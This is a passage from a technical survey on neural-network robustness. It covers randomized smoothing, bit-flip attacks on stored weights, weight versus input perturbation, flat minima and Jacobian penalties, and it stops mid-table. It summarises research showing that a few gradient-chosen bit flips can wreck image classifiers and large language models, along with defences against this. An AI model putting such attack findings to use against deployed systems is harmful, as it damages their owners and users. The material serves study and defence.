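These radii are small. On a 224 × 224 image, noise with σ = 0.5 has a typical length of 194, about 167 times the radius of 1.16 calculated above. An ℓ∞ attack can change all 150,528 values at once, so a certified ℓ2 radius of 0.5 covers every such attack only if each value changes by at most about a third of a brightness level. The leaderboard's ImageNet attacks can change each value by up to four levels. The factor of √d that makes random noise harmless therefore also limits the radius that stability under noise can certify.

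Certification is also slow. Nobody can compute p_A exactly for a large network, so Cohen and colleagues estimated it from 100,000 noisy copies of each image and accepted a 0.1% chance of certifying too large a radius. This took 110 seconds per ImageNet image, while classifying an image without certifying it took 100 copies and 0.15 seconds. Even if all 100,000 copies get the same label, the proven radius cannot exceed about 3.8σ, because the sample cannot rule out a tiny error rate.

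#### Smoothing in 2025

The original method needs a base classifier trained on noisy images, since ordinary training doesn't include such strong noise. Researchers now usually remove the noise with a second network before classifying the image. *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift* (2025) explains that this lets them use a classifier that someone else has already trained. The guarantee still applies because the theorem makes no assumptions about the base classifier, so the two networks together can serve as the base classifier. *Dual Randomized Smoothing* (2025) describes diffusion models, which many image generators use, as highly effective at removing the noise, with state-of-the-art results from off-the-shelf networks. The paper aims to replace the original method's single noise level, which forces a compromise between accuracy on unaltered images and large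 radii.

*Adaptive Diffusion Denoised Smoothing* (2025) combined a diffusion model with a classifier that is 88.6% accurate on ordinary ImageNet images, and certified 250 images at noise levels from 1.0 to 2.0. Classifying several denoised versions of each noisy copy and taking a vote raised certified accuracy but lowered accuracy on unaltered images. The vote increases the lead of the most common class, which enlarges the certified radius for images the classifier already gets right. Better denoisers have made the method more practical, but it still uses the same formula for the radius and still needs many samples.

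### Chosen and random bit flips

Faults in the stored weights show a similar gap. *Bit-Flip Attack* (2019) introduced a search that uses the gradient of the loss with respect to the weights to find the most damaging bits, and the attacker needs to flip only a few of them. The subtitle of *Terminal Brain Damage* (2019) refers to "graceless degradation", in contrast to the graceful degradation that early researchers expected.

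In a very small network, there is hardly any gap between random and chosen perturbations. The example network has eight weights, or 64 bits if each is a signed 8-bit integer. At x = (1, 1, 0.5), 33 of the 64 possible single-bit flips change the class, so a random flip changes it about half the time.

Larger networks with 32-bit floating-point weights have a smaller share of harmful bits, but still a substantial one. In *Hessian-aware Training for Enhancing DNNs Resilience to Parameter Corruptions*, Pranto, Kim and colleagues (2025) flipped every bit of an MNIST network with 21,840 parameters, one at a time. In 48% of the parameters, flipping a single bit could reduce accuracy by more than a tenth. Most of these harmful bits were the highest exponent bit, and flipping it can turn 0.002 into 6.8 × 10³⁵. If each of these parameters has just one harmful bit, about 1.5% of all bits are harmful,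 and 46 random flips are more likely than not to hit one. A training method that makes the loss less sensitive to the weights reduced the share of parameters with a harmful bit to 39%.

Integer weights limit the damage, since flipping a bit in an 8-bit number cannot multiply it by 10³⁸, but a few critical bits remain. *Rotated Robustness* (Liu and Chen, 2026) tested OPT-125M, a small language model, with 8-bit weights. In each of 500 trials, every bit had a 0.0003 probability of being flipped, so roughly 200,000 bits flipped across the approximately 85 million weights tested. Most trials barely affected the model, but in 26 its perplexity, a measure of how badly it predicts text, rose above 100, reaching 6,442 in the worst case.

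Liu and Chen then traced some of these collapses to individual bits and found that flipping one bit was enough to reproduce the damage. If every collapse were caused by a single bit, about 180 critical bits among 680 million would explain the observed rate. A random flip would then have about one chance in 4 million of hitting a critical bit, while an attacker who can find these bits would need only one attempt.

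Random bit flips therefore usually do almost nothing but occasionally destroy the model, whereas Gaussian noise in many inputs adds up to a moderate effect that varies little between trials. The average damage from bit flips is a poor guide for an engineer who has to avoid a collapse. The crash variance of El-Mhamdi and colleagues assumes that no single component matters much, and the bits that destroy the model violate that assumption.

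The results extend to larger models. Liu and Chen cite an attack that ruined a version of LLaMA3-8B with 8-bit weights by flipping three bits out of about 64 billion. *SBFA* (2025) reports that one chosen flip reduced the accuracy of several large language models to nearly zero, and that critical bits exist in many layers and types of parameter. *Analyzing Single-Bit Flips on LLMs and Their Backbone-Matched VLMs* (2026) reports that accuracy does not reflect all the damage, and also examines how a flip's effects vary across inputs. It describes single flips as especially realistic because an attacker may find it easier to flip one vulnerable bit in real memory than several.

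#### Narrowing the gap

In the collapses that Liu and Chen traced, the damaged weights all multiplied the same internal signal, which reached about 6 while neighbouring signals mostly stayed between −0.2 and 0.2. An error in a weight changes the next sum by the error times the signal, so the same flip changes the sum about 30 times as much when the signal is 6 as when it is 0.2.

Their defence spreads large signals over many channels by rotating the signals and applying the opposite rotation to the weights. In exact arithmetic, the network still computes the same function. A full rotation turns one signal of size s into d signals of size s/√d, so no weight multiplies an unusually large signal. In 1,000 trials with random bit flips, none of the tested models collapsed. Matching the damage that one critical flip did without the defence took thousands of flips. The rotation added 5% to 14% to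 the time needed to process a prompt on four representative models. The defence protects only one type of weight, so an attacker could still target other stored numbers, such as the scaling factors.

For small networks, a designer can get a guarantee against chosen bit flips. In *Verification of Bit-Flip Attacks against Quantized Neural Networks*, Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2025) present a tool that proves that no allowed bit flip can change the network's answer anywhere in a given region of inputs, or identifies the vulnerable parameters. Unlike randomised smoothing, it certifies the network itself, without sampling. It succeeded for most of the networks they tested, which had 30 to 5,120 hidden neurons and 4- to 8-bit weights.

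## Does robustness to altered inputs carry over to altered weights?

A network that resists altered inputs can still be very sensitive to faults in its neurons and weights, because these faults affect the output through derivatives other than the input Jacobian. Mathematically, robustness carries over mainly in the other direction: a network that withstands changes to its first-layer weights also withstands changes to its inputs.

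### Each layer has its own derivative

The chain rule splits the input Jacobian at any layer l:

J = BₗAₗ

Here Aₗ holds the derivatives of that layer's activations with respect to the inputs, and Bₗ holds the derivatives of the outputs with respect to those activations. A change in the input passes through both matrices, but an error in one of the layer's activations passes only through Bₗ. El Mhamdi and colleagues therefore treat a failing layer as the failing input of a shorter network that starts at that layer.

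In the example network at x = (1, 1, 0.5), the derivatives at the hidden layer are (1, −2), and the input gradient is (0, −3, 7). Crashes of hidden neurons give an output variance of 3.25p, compared with 16.5p for crashes of inputs. The output is therefore more sensitive to input crashes here, but a small addition reverses that.

Suppose we add two hidden neurons with the same incoming weights as h₁ and connect them to the output with weights of 10 and −10. Their contributions cancel for every input, so the network's function, input Jacobian and adversarial examples don't change. At this input each new neuron outputs 1.5, so if one of them crashes, y changes by 15. The variance from hidden-neuron crashes rises from 3.25p to 453.25p.

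So no guarantee about altered inputs is enough to limit the damage from internal faults. Training is unlikely to produce such an extreme pair, and weight decay would shrink it. But milder cancellations are possible in any wide layer, and an attack on the input may never expose them.

### From crashed neurons to weights

Proposition 7 of *Fatal Brain Damage* connects the derivatives used in the crash formula with the derivatives with respect to the weights. Suppose the weight Wᵢⱼ multiplies the activation aⱼ on its way into the sum sᵢ. The weight affects the output only through that sum, so

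∂y/∂Wᵢⱼ = (∂y/∂sᵢ) × aⱼ

Multiplying by the weight and adding up over all the weights that leave neuron j gives

Σᵢ Wᵢⱼ ∂y/∂Wᵢⱼ = aⱼ Σᵢ Wᵢⱼ ∂y/∂sᵢ = aⱼ ∂y/∂aⱼ

The negative of the right-hand side is the linear prediction of the change in y when neuron j crashes. For the third input of the example network, the outgoing weights are 1 and −3, and the derivatives with respect to them are 0.5 and −1. The left-hand side is 0.5 + 3 = 3.5, and the right-hand side is 0.5 × 7 = 3.5. El Mhamdi and colleagues use the identity to calculate the crash variance of any layer from weight derivatives, which are more commonly used than derivatives with respect to activations.

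The identity covers only the sum over a neuron's outgoing weights, and terms of opposite sign can cancel. For x₁ the two terms are 2 and −2. The formula therefore predicts that a crash of x₁ does nothing, but that losing just one of its two weights moves y by 2. (The actual changes are −1.5 and +1, because a neuron switches off in each case.)

If each of the six first-layer weights crashes independently, the linear variance is 22.25p, close to the 21.25p for crashes of whole inputs. Adding the cancelling pair of neurons raises the variance from weight crashes to about 1,072p but leaves the linear variance from input crashes at 21.25p. A small variance from input crashes is therefore not evidence that the individual weights matter little.

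### From first-layer weights to inputs

Ma and Ying (2021), in *On Linear Stability of SGD and Input-Smoothness of Neural Networks*, start from the fact that the input enters a network only through the product W₁x. Let u be the list of derivatives of y with respect to the first layer's sums. The derivatives with respect to the first-layer weights form the matrix uxᵀ, whose length is ‖u‖₂‖x‖₂ if length means the square root of the sum of the squared entries. The input gradient is W₁ᵀu, whose length is at most ‖W₁‖₂‖u‖₂. Eliminating u gives

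‖∇ₓy‖₂ ≤ (‖W₁‖₂ / ‖x‖₂) × ‖∇_W₁ y‖₂

In the example network, u is (1, −2), the weight gradient has length 3.35, ‖W₁‖₂ is 3.42 and ‖x‖₂ is 1.5. The bound on the length of the input gradient is therefore 7.65, and the true length is 7.62.

A related argument needs no first-order approximation. Any change δ to the input has the same effect as a change V to the first-layer weights:

W₁(x + δ) = (W₁ + V)x, where V = W₁δxᵀ / ‖x‖₂²

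The length of V is at most ‖W₁‖₂‖δ‖₂/‖x‖₂. For the best ℓ2 attack of length 0.1 on the example network, V has length 0.23, spread over six weights. If no weight change of length 0.23 can alter the class at this input, no ℓ2 attack of length 0.1 can either. Ma and Ying replace input changes with weight changes in this way to extend their results from the training examples to nearby inputs.

A weight change cannot generally be exchanged for an input change. When the first layer has more neurons than the network has inputs, some weight changes alter the sums in combinations that no input change can produce. In the network with the cancelling pair, changing one of the new neurons' weights upsets the cancellation, but no change to the input does. The bound does not involve the weights in later layers at all. A weight change also affects every input at once, while an attacker can choose a different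 change for each image.

### Flat minima and smooth functions

Training ends near a minimum of the loss. The minimum is flat if small changes to the weights barely raise the loss, and sharp if they raise it a lot. Networks at flat minima tend to do better on new data, and Ma and Ying used the first-layer bound to explain why.

They assume a squared loss, ½(y − t)², and a network that fits every training example exactly. The second derivative of the loss with respect to a weight w is

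(∂y/∂w)² + (y − t) ∂²y/∂w²

The last term vanishes because y = t. Adding up over all the weights gives the trace of the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives. It equals the average of ‖∇_W y‖² over the training data, and it is small at a flat minimum. Combined with the first-layer bound, this gives

average of ‖∇ₓy‖₂² ≤ (‖W₁‖₂² / min ‖x‖₂²) × trace

If the example network had x = (1, 1, 0.5) as its only training example, with a target of 0.5, the trace would be 13.75, with 11.25 from the first-layer weights and 2.5 from the output weights. The bound on the squared input gradient would then be 71.5, compared with a true value of 58. So a flat minimum implies that the function changes slowly around the training examples, provided the first-layer weights are not too large and the inputs are not too small.

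The learning rate helps determine how flat the minimum is. Near a minimum with curvature a, one step of gradient descent with learning rate η multiplies the distance to the minimum by 1 − ηa. If a exceeds 2/η, every step overshoots by more than the last, and training cannot settle there. Ma and Ying prove a version of this for stochastic gradient descent, the usual training method, which uses a few examples at each step. At a minimum where stochastic gradient descent is stable, the squared derivative of y with respect to any one weight averages at most 2/η over the training data.

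Their experiments fit the theory. They trained a fully connected network on FashionMNIST and a convolutional network on CIFAR-10, using various learning rates and batch sizes. The sizes of the weight gradient and the input gradient were strongly correlated across the trained networks, and higher learning rates and smaller batches tended to make both smaller. The experiments measured only gradients, so any conclusion about resistance to real attacks depends on a theorem about inputs near the training data.

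In *Improving Adversarial Robustness of Attribution via Implicit Regularization*, Mehrpanah, Gamba and Azizpour (2026) extend the link to input curvature, which is how fast the input gradient changes as the input changes. They study attribution maps, which use the input gradient to show which pixels influenced an answer. An attacker can distort these maps. They prove that a higher learning rate lowers input curvature on average, and they report more robust maps with almost no extra computation. Lower curvature should also make the first-order approximation accurate over a longer distance.

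The proof holds only if a ratio comparing the size of the activations with the sizes of the weights and the layer-wise Jacobians does not fall as the learning rate rises. The benefit also often did not extend to maps based on attention weights, which are common for transformers.

### The rescaling objection

Flatness depends partly on how a network's weights are scaled, and the weights can be rescaled without changing the function the network computes. Earlier sections did this to the example network by doubling the weights into one hidden neuron and halving the weight out of it. The same works for a whole ReLU layer if all the incoming weights and biases are multiplied by a positive number c and all the outgoing weights are divided by c. The table shows the effect at x = (1, 1, 0.5).

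| | c = 1 | c = 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Input gradient | (0, −3, 7) | (0, −3, 7) |
| Variance from hidden-neuron crashes | 3.25p | 3.25p |
| Variance from noise of standard deviation σ in every weight | 13.75σ² | about 250σ² |
| Variance from noise of r times each weight's size | 25.5r² | 25.5r² |

Crash errors stay the same because a neuron whose output is ten times as large has a tenth of the influence per unit of output. But weight noise of a fixed size does far more harm after the rescaling, mainly because errors in the output weights now multiply signals ten times as large. Since the scaling factor c can be any positive number, the same function can belong to an arbitrarily sharp minimum.

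Laurent Dinh and colleagues made this argument in 2017. Ma and Ying accept that it shows a network can generalise well without being at a flat minimum, but they point out that flatness could still be sufficient for good generalisation. The rescaling also leaves their first-layer bound unchanged. At c = 10, the first-layer weights are ten times as large and the gradient with respect to them is a tenth as large, so the bound is still 7.65.

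Stutz, Hein and Schiele (2021), in *Relating Adversarially Robust Generalization to Flat Minima*, demonstrated the problem on an adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network. The largest eigenvalue of its Hessian, a common measure of sharpness, was 1,990. Doubling the weights lowered it to 505, and halving them raised it to 7,936. Neither change affected the network's adversarial robustness.

#### Why training rarely exploits this freedom

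Ma and Ying reply that gradient descent does not find networks with badly unbalanced layers. An identity like Proposition 7 explains why. A step of gradient descent changes the sum of the squares of a group of weights in proportion to Σ w ∂L/∂w. For a ReLU neuron, Σ w ∂L/∂w is the same for the incoming weights (counting the bias) as for the outgoing ones, so a small step changes both sums of squares by about the same amount. In the example network, the derivatives of y give 2 × 1 − 1 × 1 + 1 × 0.5 = 1.5 for the incoming weights of h₁ and 1 × 1.5 = 1.5 for its one outgoing weight. Using the derivatives of the loss instead multiplies both by the same factor.

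With very small steps, the sums of squares on the two sides of the neuron therefore rise and fall together. In Ma and Ying's FashionMNIST network, the norm of the first weight matrix rose from 1.03 to 2.26 over the first 20,000 steps, but only to 2.27 by step 50,000.

#### Errors that scale with the weights

The objection is also much weaker if the errors scale with the weights, as the last row of the table shows. Integer storage has this property when each layer has its own range. The largest weight in the layer sets the range, so multiplying all the layer's weights by c also multiplies the error from each bit flip by c.

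At c = 10, the example network's largest first-layer weight is 30 in absolute value, and its output weights are 0.1 and −0.2. With one 8-bit range for the whole network, flipping a sign bit changes any weight by about 30, and a flip in the first output weight changes y by about 450. With a separate range for each layer, the same flip changes that weight by 0.2 and y by about 3, the same change in y as at c = 1.

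In *Random and Adversarial Bit Error Robustness*, Stutz, Chandramoorthy and colleagues (2021) flipped random bits in 8-bit CIFAR-10 networks and measured how much the choice of range affected the test error.

| Storage | No flips | 0.05% of bits flipped | 0.5% of bits flipped |
|---|---|---|---|
| One range for the network | 4.63% | 86.01% | 90.71% |
| One range per layer | 4.36% | 5.51% | 24.76% |
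| One range per layer, improved format | 4.32% | 5.10% | 11.28% |

The improved format allows an asymmetric range, stores unsigned integers and rounds to the nearest value instead of truncating. Without faults, the three versions are almost equally accurate, but at the lower fault rate the accuracy of one falls close to chance while that of the others barely changes. Fault tolerance can therefore depend heavily on the storage format, which the input Jacobian of the original network does not reflect.

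Even when each layer has its own range, rescaling can change how much a bit flip alters a weight. For example, rescaling only the second hidden neuron, as in the earlier sections, raises the largest first-layer weight from 3 to 6 in absolute value. This doubles the layer's range, so a bit flip in one of the other neuron's weights changes that weight by twice as much.

### Training against altered weights

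If robustness to altered weights carries over to altered inputs, training a network to withstand weight changes should make it harder to attack. Training with noisy weights goes back to the 1990s. El Mhamdi and colleagues cite Murray and Edwards, who used it to improve the fault tolerance of networks with a single hidden layer.

With a squared-error loss (y − t)², independent noise of standard deviation σ in every weight raises the average loss by about σ²‖∇_W y‖². Training with this noise therefore penalises a large weight gradient and, through the first-layer bound, also discourages a large input gradient. But training can partly offset noise of a fixed size by making a classifier's weights larger. Doubling every weight in the example network quadruples y but only doubles the effect of the noise on y.

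*Adversarial Weight Perturbation Helps Robust Generalization* (Wu and colleagues, 2020) closes off this escape by limiting the change in each layer to a fraction γ of the length of that layer's weights. The method extends adversarial training to both inputs and weights:

minimise over the weights W: max over v of the average of max L(x + δ; W + v), with ‖δ‖ ≤ ε and ‖vₗ‖ ≤ γ‖Wₗ‖ in every layer l

At each training step, the method adversarially perturbs the images, shifts the weights slightly in the direction that raises the loss on those images, computes the update at the shifted weights, and then removes the shift. This adds about 8% to the training time.

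The weight perturbation mainly helps by reducing robust overfitting, a common problem in adversarial training where accuracy under attack keeps rising on the training images but falls on the test images late in training. After 200 passes through CIFAR-10, an 18-layer residual network correctly classified 84% of attacked training images but only 43% of attacked test images. With γ = 0.01, the weight perturbation raised accuracy on attacked test images at the end of training from 44.44% to 54.73%. The gain is much smaller if training stops when this accuracy peaks. With γ = 0.005, the peak rose from 52.79% to 55.39%.

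Random weight changes were a poor substitute for chosen ones. They hardly improved robustness with γ up to 0.3, and they reduced it from 0.6 on. Random changes had to be 200 times as large as chosen ones (γ = 1 instead of 0.005) to flatten the loss as much.

More tolerance of weight changes did not always mean more robustness to attack. Wu and colleagues obtained the flattest loss at γ = 0.02, but accuracy under attack fell on both the training and the test images. *Robust Weight Perturbation for Adversarial Training* also found that robustness rose and then fell as the weight perturbation grew, and attributed the gain mainly to less overfitting. When the weights were perturbed using only images with a high loss, overfitting continued and robustness got worse. Using only images with a low loss worked better than using all of them. In one comparison on CIFAR-10, this raised accuracy under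 projected gradient descent from 58.57% to 62.87%, but accuracy under an attack that follows a different loss rose only from 55.78% to 56.62%.

#### Flatness across training methods

Stutz, Hein and Schiele compared many variants of adversarial training on CIFAR-10. They measured flatness by how much the loss on attacked images rose when they changed the weights. Random changes to each layer were at most half as long as the layer's weight vector, and changes chosen to raise the loss were at most 0.075% as long. Because these limits are relative, rescaling the layers does not affect the results. The table groups the methods by their error under AutoAttack at the end of training.

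| Robustness | Error under attack | Rise in loss, random changes | Rise in loss, chosen changes | Error under attack with early stopping |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good | 54.3% | 0.40 | 2.00 | 53.6% |
| Average | 58.7% | 0.69 | 2.9 | 56.0% |
| Poor | 61.0% | 1.21 | 4.67 | 54.4% |

Across all the networks, the loss under attack had a correlation of 0.85 with the rise in loss from random weight changes and 0.54 with the rise from chosen ones. The relationship is strong, but the last column suggests that it mostly reflects overfitting. When training stopped early, the methods with poor final robustness did almost as well as the good ones. Early stopping also led to flatter minima, so flatness seems to indicate how far a network has overfitted more than how robust its training method can make it.

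These results concern the loss on attacked images, but a fault-tolerant network has to keep working on ordinary ones, so they are not evidence about fault tolerance. Stutz, Hein and Schiele warn that flatness of the ordinary loss cannot be expected to track adversarial robustness. They also compared only forms of adversarial training. A more robust network can therefore be flatter than other adversarially trained networks and still lose more accuracy to faults than an ordinary network does. Most of the fault tests described earlier found that more robust networks did lose more accuracy than ordinary ones.

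Recent work also casts doubt on flatness as a general sign of a good network. *A Function-Centric Perspective on Flat and Sharp Minima* (2025) compared ordinary training with training that used weight decay, data augmentation or sharpness-aware minimisation, a method designed to find flat minima. In high-dimensional problems, these methods typically led to sharper minima, yet the resulting networks often generalised better and were more robust to perturbations on average. This average does not settle how the networks behave under attack. The paper argues that sharpness reflects the complexity of the function a network has learned.

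### Training against bit errors

Flatness describes the effect of small changes to the weights, but a bit flip can change a weight enormously. Methods that protect stored weights therefore have to limit both the size of the error and the network's sensitivity to it.

Stutz, Chandramoorthy and colleagues combined their improved storage format with two changes to training. One, clipping, keeps every weight within a fixed range, such as −0.1 to 0.1. Large differences between the outputs for different classes still lower the loss, but without large weights the network has to produce them from many small ones, so each weight matters less. Smaller weights alone would not help, because the bit errors shrink in proportion.

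The other change is to flip random bits during training. Each step computes the gradient once with the intact weights and once with a corrupted copy, then uses both. On CIFAR-10 this let the memory run at a lower voltage, which saved about 20% of the energy with 8-bit weights and reduced accuracy by less than 0.8 points.

To defend against an attacker, they replaced the random flips with flips chosen by gradient ascent on the loss. With up to 320 chosen flips, the test error was 26.22%, compared with over 90% for an unprotected network. Clipping and random flips alone also gave surprisingly good protection against chosen flips. Random errors thus helped far more here than in the experiments by Wu and colleagues, perhaps because a bit flip is a much larger change than the noise they used.

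Pranto and colleagues compared their training method, which penalises the largest eigenvalues of the Hessian, with existing methods that look for flat minima. Their method reduced the share of parameters with a harmful bit from 48% to 39% in the MNIST network described earlier. The share was 49% with sharpness-aware minimisation, and 48% and 47% with two other methods.

This is weaker evidence against flatness than it seems. In the paper's measurements on MNIST, the average trace of the Hessian was 124 with ordinary training, 134 with sharpness-aware minimisation and 87 with the new method. Sharpness-aware minimisation did not find a flatter minimum in this network, so its failure doesn't show that a flatter one wouldn't help. The new method did lower the trace, but it still left about 80% of the vulnerable parameters in place. That is unsurprising, because curvature at the current weights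 is little help in predicting what happens when a flip multiplies one of them by 10³⁸.

#### Small gradients that do not help

*LEAN* (Rahaman and Bhunia, 2026) separates the two factors that determine the damage from a bit flip. To first order, the damage is the size of the loss gradient for the affected weight times the distance the flip moves that weight. With 8-bit storage, flipping the sign bit of any weight in a layer moves that weight by the same distance, about the size of the layer's largest weight. In an 18-layer residual network trained on CIFAR-10, the most sensitive 1% of the weights accounted for 19.5% of the total predicted damage.

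Their training method uses one penalty to shrink unusually large weights, which shortens the distance, and another to reduce the gradients of the most sensitive weights. They then flipped bits to check whether the actual damage had fallen. In the table, a weight counts as sensitive if its predicted damage exceeds the cutoff for the top 1% in the original network.

| Training | Sensitive weights | Average rise in loss from the 100 worst flips found |
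|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 1.00% | 0.031 |
| Smaller gradients only, strong penalty | 0.35% | 0.031 |
| Smaller range only | 0.13% | 0.012 |
| Both | 0.11% | 0.009 |

Reducing only the gradients made the network look almost three times safer by the first-order measure, but the worst flips did as much damage as before. This is the weight equivalent of gradient masking. A large change to the weights can do harm even when the derivative at their current values is small.

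Rahaman and Bhunia also tested the networks against an attacker who searches for the most damaging bits. Without error correction, the networks from every training method they compared, including their own, fell to chance accuracy within 50 to 100 flips. When they assumed that an error-correcting code repaired all flips in the high-order bits of the most sensitive 1% of the weights, their network still had about 94% accuracy after 300 flips in all three training runs. The ordinary network with the same protection had failed by 200 flips.

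## Does a smaller input Jacobian make a network robust?

When Rahaman and Bhunia shrank only the gradients of the most sensitive weights, the worst bit flips did as much damage as before. Shrinking the input Jacobian can fail in the same way, but it often works better because an attacker makes only a small change to the input, while flipping a high-order bit changes a weight by a large amount. Adversarial training and training with random noise both penalise the Jacobian without computing it, and researchers have also penalised it directly.

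### The penalties behind noise training and adversarial training

Suppose that every training input receives fresh Gaussian noise ξ, with standard deviation σ in each value. To second order, the output becomes

y(x + ξ) ≈ y + g·ξ + ½ ξᵀHξ

where g is the input gradient and H is the matrix of second derivatives of y with respect to the inputs. Each ξᵢ averages zero, each ξᵢ² averages σ², and products of different entries average zero. With target t, the average squared error is therefore

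(y − t)² + σ²‖g‖² + σ²(y − t) Σ ∂²y/∂xᵢ²

With several outputs, these terms add up and ‖g‖² becomes ‖J‖_F², the squared Frobenius norm of the Jacobian.

The last term depends on curvature and can be negative, so it would make a poor penalty by itself. Bishop (1995), in *Training with Noise is Equivalent to Tikhonov Regularization*, showed that it becomes negligible by the end of training. A flexible network with plenty of data learns to predict the average target for each input, with an error of order σ². The average of y − t is therefore also of order σ², which makes the curvature term of order σ⁴. This holds even when individual errors are large, because only their average matters. (Bishop's equation has an extra factor of one half on this term, apparently by mistake, but this does not affect the argument.) The curvature term can remain if the network is too small to fit the average target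 or if training stops early.

Bishop also derived the penalty for cross-entropy. For a two-class classifier with one output, it is ½σ²p(1 − p)‖g‖², where p is the predicted probability of the correct class. The factor p(1 − p) is largest when the two classes are equally probable and close to zero when either is nearly certain.

Adversarial training replaces the average over noise with the worst case. An attack of size ε raises the loss by about ε times the dual norm of the loss gradient, so training on attacked inputs adds a penalty of about that size to the loss. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues prove this equivalence for the original method of Goodfellow and colleagues, which averages the loss on unaltered and attacked inputs and so halves the penalty. With ℓ2 attacks, the result is double backpropagation, which Harris Drucker and Yann LeCun introduced in 1991 to improve accuracy on new data.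 The name refers to the second backward pass needed to differentiate the gradient.

The table gives the added terms for a two-class network with cross-entropy, and their values for the example network at x = (1, 1, 0.5).

| Training with | Added to the loss | Example network |
|---|---|---|
| Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ | ½σ²p(1 − p)‖g‖₂² | 6.8σ² |
| ℓ2 attacks of size ε | ε(1 − p)‖g‖₂ | 2.9ε |
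| ℓ∞ attacks of size ε | ε(1 − p)‖g‖₁ | 3.8ε |

Small input noise raises the loss roughly in proportion to σ², while a small attack raises it roughly in proportion to its size ε. In the example network, noise with σ = 0.05 has a typical length of 0.087 and adds 0.017 to the loss. An ℓ2 attack of the same length adds about 0.25, nearly 15 times as much, and halving both sizes doubles this ratio. Training with small noise therefore penalises the gradient only weakly, which fits the earlier finding that noise training protects less well against attacks than adversarial training does.

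### Penalising the Jacobian directly

A direct penalty needs no attack during training. Jakubovitz and Giryes (2018), in *Improving DNN Robustness to Adversarial Attacks using Jacobian Regularization*, justified one with the formula for the distance to the decision boundary, which divides the margin by ‖J_c − Jₖ‖₂. The length of this difference is at most √2 ‖J‖_F, so to first order

distance ≥ smallest margin / (√2 ‖J‖_F)

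In the example network, with the score for class B fixed at zero, the bound is 0.046, while the true distance is 0.066. If the two scores were y/2 and −y/2, the decisions would be the same but the bound would be exact. The Frobenius norm also counts equal increases in every score, which cannot change the class.

They trained convolutional networks normally and then continued training with the penalty. They measured robustness with DeepFool, an attack that repeatedly steps to the nearest boundary predicted by the linear approximation. The table gives the average length of the change DeepFool needed, as a percentage of the length of the image.

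| Training | MNIST accuracy | MNIST change | CIFAR-10 accuracy | CIFAR-10 change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 99.08% | 20.67% | 88.79% | 1.21% |
| Adversarial | 99.03% | 22.38% | 88.88% | 1.23% |
| Jacobian penalty | 98.44% | 34.24% | 89.16% | 3.42% |
| Both | 98.00% | 36.29% | 88.49% | 6.03% |

The penalty nearly tripled the change required to fool the network on CIFAR-10 without reducing accuracy. It also did better than adversarial training against the fast gradient sign method. But the adversarial training was an early version that barely improved on ordinary training, and the tests did not include projected gradient descent. So although the results are good evidence that the penalty helps, they are weak evidence that it works better than adversarial training.

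Computing the exact Frobenius norm takes one backward pass per class, which is impractical for the thousand classes of ImageNet. Hoffman, Roberts and Yaida (2019), in *Robust Learning with Jacobian Regularization*, estimate it from a random combination of the outputs. If v is a random vector of length 1 with one entry for each of the C classes, then

‖J‖_F² = C × average of ‖vᵀJ‖₂²

and one backward pass computes vᵀJ. A single random v per image was enough, because the errors largely cancel across a batch of images.

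They compared the method with weight decay and dropout. The table shows accuracy on unaltered test images and the size of the Jacobian.

| Training | MNIST accuracy | MNIST Jacobian norm | CIFAR-10 accuracy | CIFAR-10 Jacobian norm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No regularisation | 98.9% | 32.9 | 76.8% | 115.1 |
| Weight decay | 99.2% | 4.6 | 77.8% | 29.4 |
| Dropout | 98.6% | 21.5 | 80.7% | 184.2 |
| Jacobian penalty | 99.0% | 1.1 | 75.4% | 4.0 |

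On MNIST, the network with the Jacobian penalty was the most resistant to random noise, projected gradient descent and the Carlini–Wagner attack, which searches for the smallest input change that causes an error. It was also the most resistant to noise and the Carlini–Wagner attack on CIFAR-10. Adding the penalty to adversarial training gave mixed results against strong projected gradient attacks. The adversarial training used only single-step attacks, so this comparison favors the penalty more than a modern one would.

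### Adversarial training as a norm penalty

A fairer comparison comes from Roth, Kilcher and Hofmann (2019), in *Adversarial Training is a Form of Data-dependent Operator Norm Regularization*. An operator norm of the Jacobian is the most that an input change of size 1 can move the outputs to first order:

‖J‖ₚ,q = max ‖Jv‖_q, with ‖v‖ₚ = 1

When both norms are ℓ2, the operator norm of the Jacobian J is its largest singular value. The power method is a standard way to find it. It multiplies a random vector by J, then by Jᵀ, and repeats until the vector converges to the direction that J stretches most. Roth and colleagues noticed that a multi-step attack does almost the same thing, since each step runs a forward and a backward pass through the network.

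They prove that adversarial training is equivalent to penalising this norm under three conditions:

- The whole budget lies in a region where no neuron switches on or off.
- The attack's steps are infinitely large, so that projection always returns the input to the edge of the budget.
- The attack maximises the ℓq distance between the outputs for the unaltered and the attacked input.

The last condition makes the result closer to TRADES, which also compares the two outputs, than to the training method of Mądry and colleagues. The theorem may also explain why training on single-step attacks protects poorly against iterative attacks. A single step corresponds to one iteration of the power method, which may end far from the most harmful direction.

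Roth and colleagues set the strength of the penalty so that accuracy on unaltered CIFAR-10 images matched that of adversarial training. The two methods gave equal accuracy under ten-step attacks over a range of budgets, in both a seven-layer network and a much larger residual network. More attack steps did not change the conclusions. Both methods also shrank the singular values of the Jacobian. This is strong evidence that adversarial training works largely by shrinking the Jacobian around the data. However, the penalty saves no computing, because the power method takes as many passes through the network as the attack does.

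### Results from 2024 to 2026

A penalty on the input Jacobian is applied at the training images, but an attacker can perturb images the network wasn't trained on. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues found a striking difference between the gradient norms on training and test images. They suggest that away from the training data, gradients tend to return to the sizes they had before training.

Wu and Li (2024), in *Adversarially robust generalization theory via Jacobian regularization for deep neural networks*, give the first bound on this gap for networks trained with a Jacobian penalty. They show that, to first order, the loss under an ℓ∞ attack is at most the ordinary loss plus ε times the sum of the absolute entries of J. For the example network and a budget of 0.1, this upper limit is 1.47, while the true loss under attack is 0.97. They then bound how much this penalised loss can rise from the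 training data to new data, and this second bound shrinks as the Jacobian on the training data does.

The theorem is useful for showing the direction of the effect, but its bound is far too large to indicate the size or serve as a guarantee. For inputs between 0 and 1, the part of the bound that covers the ordinary loss is at least 30r√(P/n), where r is the average sum of absolute Jacobian entries, P is the number of weights and n is the number of training images. The paper's test network had about 109,000 weights, 1,000 training images and an r of 76.7 with the strongest penalty. These values give a bound above 20,000, while a network that assigns equal probability to ten classes has a loss of 2.3.

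Wu and Li's experiment supports that direction. They trained a fully connected network on 1,000 MNIST digits and attacked it with 20 steps of projected gradient descent.

| Attack | Penalty | Accuracy on unaltered digits | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
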